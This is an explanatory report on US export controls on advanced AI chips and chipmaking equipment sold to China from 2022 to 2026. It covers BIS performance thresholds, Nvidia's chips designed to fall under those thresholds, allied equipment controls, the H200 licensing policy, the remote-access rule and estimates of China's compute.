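
Flynn and Khan had advised the United States to limit China's chipmaking first and keep selling China most chips in the meantime. On 7 October 2022, BIS instead issued a single rule restricting both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It rewrote the chip limits a year later, after Nvidia designed two products to fit just outside them, and in December 2024 it added controls on the memory that AI chips depend on. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own equipment controls in 2023.

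### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule, gave mostly military reasons for the controls. It stated that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to refine calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited AI surveillance of Chinese citizens.

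BIS said it restricted sales to civilian buyers too because of military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. If a chip sold to a shopping company can end up in a weapons laboratory, sellers lack the information they need to comply with a ban on military customers. Khan had seen the same problem with front companies but still preferred to allow civilian sales. BIS instead chose a presumption of denial for all Chinese buyers of the chips.

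The law firm Covington's summary, *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), links the rule to a speech that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave three weeks earlier. Sullivan said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The NSCAI had asked for a two-generation lead the year before. BIS later described the rule as consistent with Sullivan's policy but denied that it was a protective trade measure. The stated reasons did not include careless AI development, which had worried Khan and Brundage's group.

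### How BIS measured a chip

Under the October 2022 rule, a seller needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these tests:

- **Processing power:** its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, was 4,800 or more.
- **Interconnect:** it could exchange data with other chips, not counting its working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

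Companies complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning, so BIS published a cleaner version of the first test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and named the result total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. For most AI chips, TPP is therefore the advertised speed in trillions of FLOP/s times the bit length.

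Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can perform 156 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992

The H100, released in 2022, can perform about 495 trillion:

2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Both chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the score is the same. If the scores at different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts. The formula excludes the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

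The A100 exceeds the processing limit by 4 percent, and its NVLink connections to other chips run at 600 GB/s, exactly the interconnect limit. BIS almost certainly set the limits with this chip in mind.

### Nvidia's first workaround

The interconnect test made sense because a large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting. A chip with fast processing and slow links might therefore suit a business that needs only a few chips, but work poorly in a large cluster.

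A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by designing a chip that failed one. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's 900 GB/s also cut to 400. Each chip's ordinary connection to its server adds some capacity, but the total stays below the rule's 600 GB/s threshold.

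The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the processing limit, but was legal to sell to China without a licence. Biren, a Chinese company whose chips TSMC made, also lowered the advertised transfer rate of its BR100 to just under 600 GB/s.

Slower links between chips only mildly hindered training, because developers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data or calculate while the data is moving. After a year of studying the controls, BIS concluded that chips outside them could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to that of the restricted chips.

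### The October 2023 limits

BIS published its revision on 17 October 2023. National Law Review and Baker McKenzie both report that it removed the interconnect test. One of BIS's replies to public comments describes the test as retained, but it doesn't appear in the new limits themselves. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

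Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal pieces and sells each as a separate chip. Each piece has a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each also has only a quarter of the H100's 814 square millimetres, so its density is still 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92. To get below that limit, the designer has to spread the same processing over much more silicon, which makes every chip more expensive. Cutting the H100 into ten pieces would work, since each would have a TPP just under 1,600, but the buyer would have ten times as many chips to connect.

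A second tier covered less powerful data-centre chips. These had a density below 5.92 and either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller could ship them to China without a full licence after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object.

The new rule restricted both the A800 and the H800. It was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia to start applying for licences immediately.

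BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, because it had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Applications for most of the added countries had a presumption of approval, since the aim was to catch diversion. Khan had wanted to require licences for remote access, but BIS only asked cloud companies and others for comments on it.

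### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was from the same generation as the H100 but had most of its processing power disabled. It can perform 148 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 was 1.3 percent below the 2,400 needed to enter the second tier by the first route. The second route has a lower TPP threshold of 1,600 but also requires a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's density was about 9 percent below that. Nvidia could therefore sell the chip to China with neither a licence nor a notification.

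| Chip | TPP | NVLink speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence needed for China, October 2022 rule | Licence needed for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

BIS no longer counted interconnect bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the H20, its chip for China, the full 900 GB/s. BIS had never counted memory either, and the H20 has 96 GB at 4 TB/s, compared with the H100's 80 GB at 3.35 TB/s. During inference, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. An H20 can read a 70 GB model 57 times a second, while an H100 can read it 48 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user faster than the H100.

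Nvidia also adapted a gaming card to the rules. BIS exempted chips not meant for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company released the RTX 4090 D for China, at about 4,700.

An engineer can use a published limit to work out exactly how much performance to remove, and then improve whatever the limit doesn't count. The limit still puts anyone training a large model at a serious disadvantage, because it takes nearly seven H20s to match the raw speed of one H100. But BIS had written its limits around training, and the H20 was well suited to running models that had already been trained. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and later changed that policy.

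### Supercomputers and chips made abroad

A restriction on individual chips still lets buyers acquire many weaker ones. The October 2022 rule dealt with this partly through an end-use control on supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10^17 FLOP/s) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is about 400 racks of equipment. Anyone who knew that a chip was going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the chip was well below the ordinary limits.

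By this definition, about 1,500 H100s make a supercomputer. So do about 4,500 H20s, which each perform 44 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and would fit easily into 400 racks. A large H20 cluster could therefore break the supercomputer rule even though each chip was legal. But the rule applied only if the seller knew about the cluster, and a distributor selling a few hundred chips at a time might not know about it.

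BIS also had to reach chips that never pass through the United States, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. It used the foreign direct product rule, which it had already used against Huawei. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip that exceeds the limits and order it from TSMC, whose factory contains machines based on American technology. If TSMC knows the chip is going to China, it needs a US licence to ship it there from Taiwan, even though neither company is American.

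*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that the rule had such reach because every high-end chip in the world has some connection to American technology and China had no substitutes of equal quality.

BIS wrote one version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and another for supercomputers. A third covered a wider range of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. The 28 also included the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, which houses the TaihuLight, and the Shanghai centre that designed its processor. These two centres had got around the earlier ban on Intel's chips, and Flynn used their case to argue against restricting chips first.

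### Factories and the people who service them

For chipmaking, BIS mainly looked at what a Chinese factory produced. A seller needed a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction for chip production at a factory that made one of the following:

| Type of chip | Limit in the October 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, such as processors | 16/14 nm or below, or any non-planar transistor design |
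| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nm half-pitch or less (half the distance between repeated features) |
| NAND, the flash memory used for storage | 128 layers or more |

The logic limit is close to the 16 nm cut-off that Khan had expected to work well in the medium or long term. The approach also closed the "uniquely required" loophole in the 2020 restrictions on SMIC, because the controls covered any machine going to an advanced factory, even if it had other uses. Sellers of chipmaking equipment also needed a licence if they couldn't find out what the factory made. However, a chipmaker could evade the controls by ordering the machine for a factory next door that made older chips.

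BIS also required a licence to supply certain machines to any factory in China. All were deposition tools, which lay down thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. The new list did not include lithography machines, which were central to Khan and Flynn's plan. Extreme ultraviolet machines were already controlled, and ASML and Nikon made the advanced deep ultraviolet ones, so to restrict those BIS would need cooperation from the Dutch and Japanese governments or a much more aggressive claim of jurisdiction.

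A separate provision restricted supplies to companies in China that were developing or making chipmaking equipment. Khan and Flynn had recognised that equipment controls would give China a reason to build its own machines, and BIS tried to cut off the parts needed to build them.

BIS was more lenient toward factories in China owned by companies from the United States and many allied countries, and reviewed applications for them case by case. This mattered to Samsung and SK Hynix, which both make memory chips in China.

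Unusually, the rule also required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. US persons include American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world. Support meant shipping goods, arranging shipments or servicing machines, even when the goods had no American content. An American engineer employed by a Dutch company, for example, now needed a licence to repair a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory. ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule.

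Work at Fujian Jinhua's new factory had already stopped when it lost its foreign staff, and the restriction on US persons put the same pressure on a whole class of factories. BIS based this broad restriction on a narrower legal power. Congress had authorised it to regulate Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, and BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons.

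Commenters told BIS that foreign companies might stop hiring Americans, and that some engineers might give up their citizenship to keep working in China. In 2023, BIS clarified that clerical work and carrying out decisions others had already made did not count as support. BIS "highly discourages" renouncing citizenship to keep working in China, but has no authority over immigration.

### The Netherlands and Japan

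The United States imposed both the chip controls and the new equipment controls unilaterally. American companies immediately lost Chinese customers, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in Washington in January 2023, but they never published its terms.

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The Dutch controls followed on 1 September and covered some deposition tools and ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. Neither government named China in its rules.

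Khan and Flynn had wanted the three countries to block all exports of immersion machines to China. The Dutch rules left out two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can still make advanced chips in several passes. In October 2023, BIS claimed authority over exports of both models to advanced Chinese factories, on the ground that they contained American parts, however few. The Dutch government took over the licensing of both in September 2024.

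This was an unpublished understanding between three governments, each with its own list and timetable. The United States filled some of the gaps by extending its own law to Dutch machines. The arrangement fell short of the new forum of chip-producing countries that Khan had proposed.

### Memory and more equipment in December 2024

By late 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was worried about China's response to the controls. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) described Chinese efforts to fund local equipment makers, build more factories and create an "independent and controllable" chip industry.

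BIS responded by restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese company that designed a good processor and found a factory to make it would still depend on the three foreign suppliers of this memory. The controls covered memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. No existing memory product fell just below the limit, whereas some AI chips had fallen just below theirs. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to the two Korean suppliers.

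The limit applied to memory sold separately, not to memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep shipping the H20, with its 96 gigabytes of memory, to China, while BIS made it harder for Huawei to build a competing chip.

Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that the same package included 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tools and 140 additions to the Entity List. The additions included Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and Piotech. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports eight new and eight revised entries on the control list.

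BIS also created two new foreign direct product rules for equipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. They could apply to a foreign machine merely because it contained a chip made with American technology, as almost any modern machine does. BIS exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not equipment exported from South Korea or Taiwan.

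BIS's stated reasons had also changed a little. Besides weapons and surveillance, it now mentioned that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. This concern is closer to those of AI safety researchers than anything in the 2022 text, though the controls were still aimed at China.

### Equipment first, or everything at once?

The United States restricted chips and chipmaking equipment at almost the same time. In 2022, BIS first sent letters to three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, restricting sales to advanced Chinese factories. At the end of August, it notified Nvidia and AMD of restrictions on their best chips. The October rule then took effect in stages, with the equipment controls on 7 October, the limits on US persons on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October. In the October rule, the equipment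 controls preceded the chip controls by two weeks, a shorter gap than Flynn had in mind.

Flynn objected that a chip ban would give Chinese chipmakers the customers and money to replace imports. When a commenter raised this risk, BIS acknowledged it and replied that it had chosen "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself. This is a weak answer to Flynn, who worried about what Chinese companies would learn to make after a ban.

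A better defence is that waiting also had a drawback. Equipment controls work slowly because machines already in Chinese factories keep running, and in the meantime Chinese companies could have bought huge numbers of A100s and H100s.

Flynn's reasoning also allows for restricting chips and equipment at once, because a chip ban backfires only if China can still import equipment. If every major supplier had stopped selling in October 2022, the order of the restrictions would hardly have mattered. But Japan's controls came nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls nearly eleven. BIS had refused to delay its own rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to acquire key equipment. The allies' delay gave those buyers more than six months, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third.

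## How did US chip policy loosen and tighten from 2025 to 2026?

Through 2024, nearly every revision of the US chip controls made them stricter. In 2025 and 2026, the government changed direction several times, and some of its most important decisions never appeared in a published rule.

| Date | Decision | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Advanced AI chips need a licence almost everywhere, and so do the weights of some models | BIS rule (the AI Diffusion Rule) |
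| 9 April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Notice to the company |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Announcement |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the government | Licences and an unpublished agreement |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS will consider licences for the H200 case by case, and a 25 percent tariff applies | BIS rule and presidential proclamation |
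| 19 November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | BIS rule |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS tried to control the spread of AI chips across the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers:

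- **Close partners:** the United States and 18 others, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced few limits.
- **Arms-embargoed countries:** China, Russia and others remained under a presumption of denial, as did Macau.
- **Everyone else:** each country had an allowance of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Small orders in the middle tier, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, did not count towards the allowance. Large cloud companies could apply for a status that let them exceed the allowance, but they could keep no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim was to give industry a predictable three-year plan while limiting the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters.

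The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the rule also created a control on the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting data did not. BIS exempted models whose developers had published the weights. Flynn's objection to software controls, that companies give the software away, doesn't apply to models that companies keep to themselves. When BIS published the rule, no known model had passed the threshold.

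Companies had 120 days to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Poland, a NATO member, was one of the countries that had complained.

BIS promised a replacement but left the old text in its regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this left companies unsure whether the parts of the rule that only restated earlier guidance still applied. In mid-2026, BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reports that lawyers saw it as a clarification, since existing rules already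 restricted those subsidiaries' purchases of advanced chips.

### The H20 ban and the revenue share

In April 2025, while preparing to drop the Diffusion Rule, the administration tightened the controls on China. It told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The 2023 limits had not counted either measure. Officials said they worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for H20 inventory and supply orders it could not use.

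The ban lasted three months. On 14 July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, although the government had justified the ban on military grounds in April.

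In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The agreement was legally questionable, because US law forbids fees for export licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The government's share of H20 sales also raised very little money. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter from August to October, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

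### The H200 rule

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800, but with more and faster memory.

The rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just under the TPP limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. BIS seems again to have set its limits around existing products, but this time the rule covered only chips already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia could not repeat what it did with the A800, H800 and H20 and design a new chip to fit the limits.

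Sellers also had to meet several conditions:

- They could send China no more than half as many units of a chip as they had shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports could not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers needed.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment.

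*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* (2026) cites a CNAS estimate that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s in the United States, which would put the cap for China at about 1 million. Those chips would have more than half the processing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This is a much weaker goal than the largest possible lead, which Sullivan had wanted in 2022. BIS had also refused in 2022 to rely on separating civilian buyers from military ones, but now it left part of the screening to Chinese companies. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen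 the American technology ecosystem".

The government took its share through a tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the duty applies to certain advanced chips imported into the United States but not meant for use there. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the new licensing policy covered only exports from the United States. Chips bound for China therefore had to enter the United States first, where Nvidia paid the tariff and the laboratory tested its sample. By collecting the money on import, the government avoided the most obvious constitutional objection to the H20 agreement.

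### How many H200s reached China?

On 24 February 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May, the department had cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia had still shipped none. Beijing had told Chinese companies to pause their orders while it reviewed China's dependence on American chips.

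AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July of "minimal exports". According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, he pressed staff to approve sales faster. But American licences were no longer the main obstacle.

China began granting import licences case by case in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, and a Chinese requirement that companies keep most of their chips outside the mainland. James reports that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, a higher limit than the earlier reports gave.

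Chinese companies could satisfy both governments by using the chips in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under US export rules. That classification mattered because BIS still presumed it would deny a licence when a Chinese company wanted the same chips for a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia.

*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives the best figures for later sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Reuters also reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

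The $2.4 billion in revenue is hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 chips. At roughly $30,000 per H200, it would pay for only about 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the reported stockpile may be too high. The revenue is consistent with several companies having received 10,000 chips each.

At the speed Meta achieved with its H100s, even 10,000 H200s could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month.

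On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. BIS had issued a new rule the day before, but its main restrictions concerned remote access and sales to other countries, so they don't obviously explain the decision.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a view BIS confirmed in 2014. A company in Beijing that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. In 2021 Khan recommended requiring licences for remote access, and in 2023 BIS asked for comments on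 the idea.

In August 2026, BIS was studying how Chinese developers rented chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that had drawn attention to the practice.

The matter became urgent because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to protect relations with China.

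The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule on remote access on 16 November, days after Huang's resignation. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. The Megaspeed affair probably explains the rule's timing better than it explains the idea, which had been under discussion for years.

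The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries count too. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP in total, so in H100s:

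12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

At the speed Meta achieved, 760 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore leaves room for research and running smaller models, but training a frontier model within it would be very slow.

The BIS limit applies across data centres that are networked to work as one, so two linked sites with 400 H100s each would exceed it. Unlinked sites appear to count separately. Dividing chips between them would be of little help for a large training run but could suit inference. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that Chinese developers may now train at home and run their models overseas.

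The rule regulates chips according to how the data centre will use them, rather than treating every rental as an export. A later change of use can also require a licence. For example, a Malaysian company that bought 5,000 H100s for local customers would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, even though the chips wouldn't move.

Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat may be more useful to BIS than a fine, because an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips needs to stay on good terms with the United States. But Morrison Foerster say that some of the government's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable.

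The rule has two notable gaps. First, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. The same chips can train language models, so a data centre may have to rely on the customer's account of what it is doing. Second, the rule is worded for exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. If so, the American shell companies that worried Khan remain outside it.

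At the same time, BIS began requiring sellers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports them. BIS also made it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip ordered by certain foreign designers is not a restricted AI chip.

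Finally, it formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. It kept an exception for chips used in manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The control on model weights was the only export control the United States had written for trained models, and several companies had models above its threshold when it was removed.

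By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the new rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### The dispute over selling to China

Huang was the best-known advocate of selling to China. He had valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and argued in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The revenue pays for research, and Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to switch to Huawei's. Lutnick's hope of keeping them "addicted" relied on the same reasoning.

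This is close to Flynn's original case for continuing chip sales. The H200 policy also roughly followed Flynn's sequence, since the United States and its allies had already restricted chipmaking equipment for several years.

But Flynn assumed that Chinese companies would choose the best chips they could buy. In 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government restricted that choice by discouraging purchases of the H20, pausing orders for the H200 and then limiting deliveries, even though Chinese companies needed more compute. If the government is willing to keep better chips from Chinese companies so that they buy from Huawei, American offers to sell chips can't do much to keep China dependent on them.

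Opponents wanted to keep Chinese developers short of compute and protect the American lead. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the sales would help China's military as well as its technology companies. In September, Warren and other Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls as he met Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Huang and Amodei had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want them.

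Their disagreement partly depends on what an imported chip replaces. If a Chinese company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, Huawei loses a sale and China gains only the difference in performance. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 adds its full processing power to China's total and Huawei loses no sales. The second case is more likely while Chinese factories lack capacity, which is when the opponents' argument is strongest.

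Too few chips have been sold so far to test either side's argument well. About 80,000 chips are not enough to preserve China's dependence on Nvidia, and are far fewer than opponents feared when the rule allowed for up to a million. The tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would have raised at most about $600 million.

### Bills in Congress

Many members of Congress want to make these decisions harder for a president to reverse. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Republican Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export-control law to remote access. The Associated Press reported in November that the bill had passed the House, but it has not become law. The new BIS rule has much of the same scope, though a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one dropped the Diffusion Rule. A statute would also give the policy a stronger legal basis.

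Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American equipment controls. Other bills would require the government to track chips. In August, Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced four more bills, including one that would require an annual assessment of China's chips, data centres and AI models. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the assessment would also cover attempts to evade the controls.

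## Did the export controls hold back Chinese AI?

The controls have almost certainly left China with less computing power and weaker chips than it would otherwise have. Their effect on Chinese models is much harder to judge, because the best ones usually match American models within a year.

### How much compute China has

In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled or rented. The results appear in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy:

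| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide, and only about 65 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. In a second ChinaTalk article, another analyst started from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished, though the second warned that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

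Legal chip imports are fairly easy to estimate from sellers' accounts, but smuggling is far harder to estimate. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, those chips supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000 of them. The rest depends largely on a guess about the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI put at 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If the true figure were 1.6 million, most of the compute inside China would be contraband. One new case can also change these estimates a lot. Zakaria's figure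 for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single indictment.

Trade statistics provide a partial check on the smuggling estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with billions of dollars of smuggling, but it isn't enough to determine which estimate is best.

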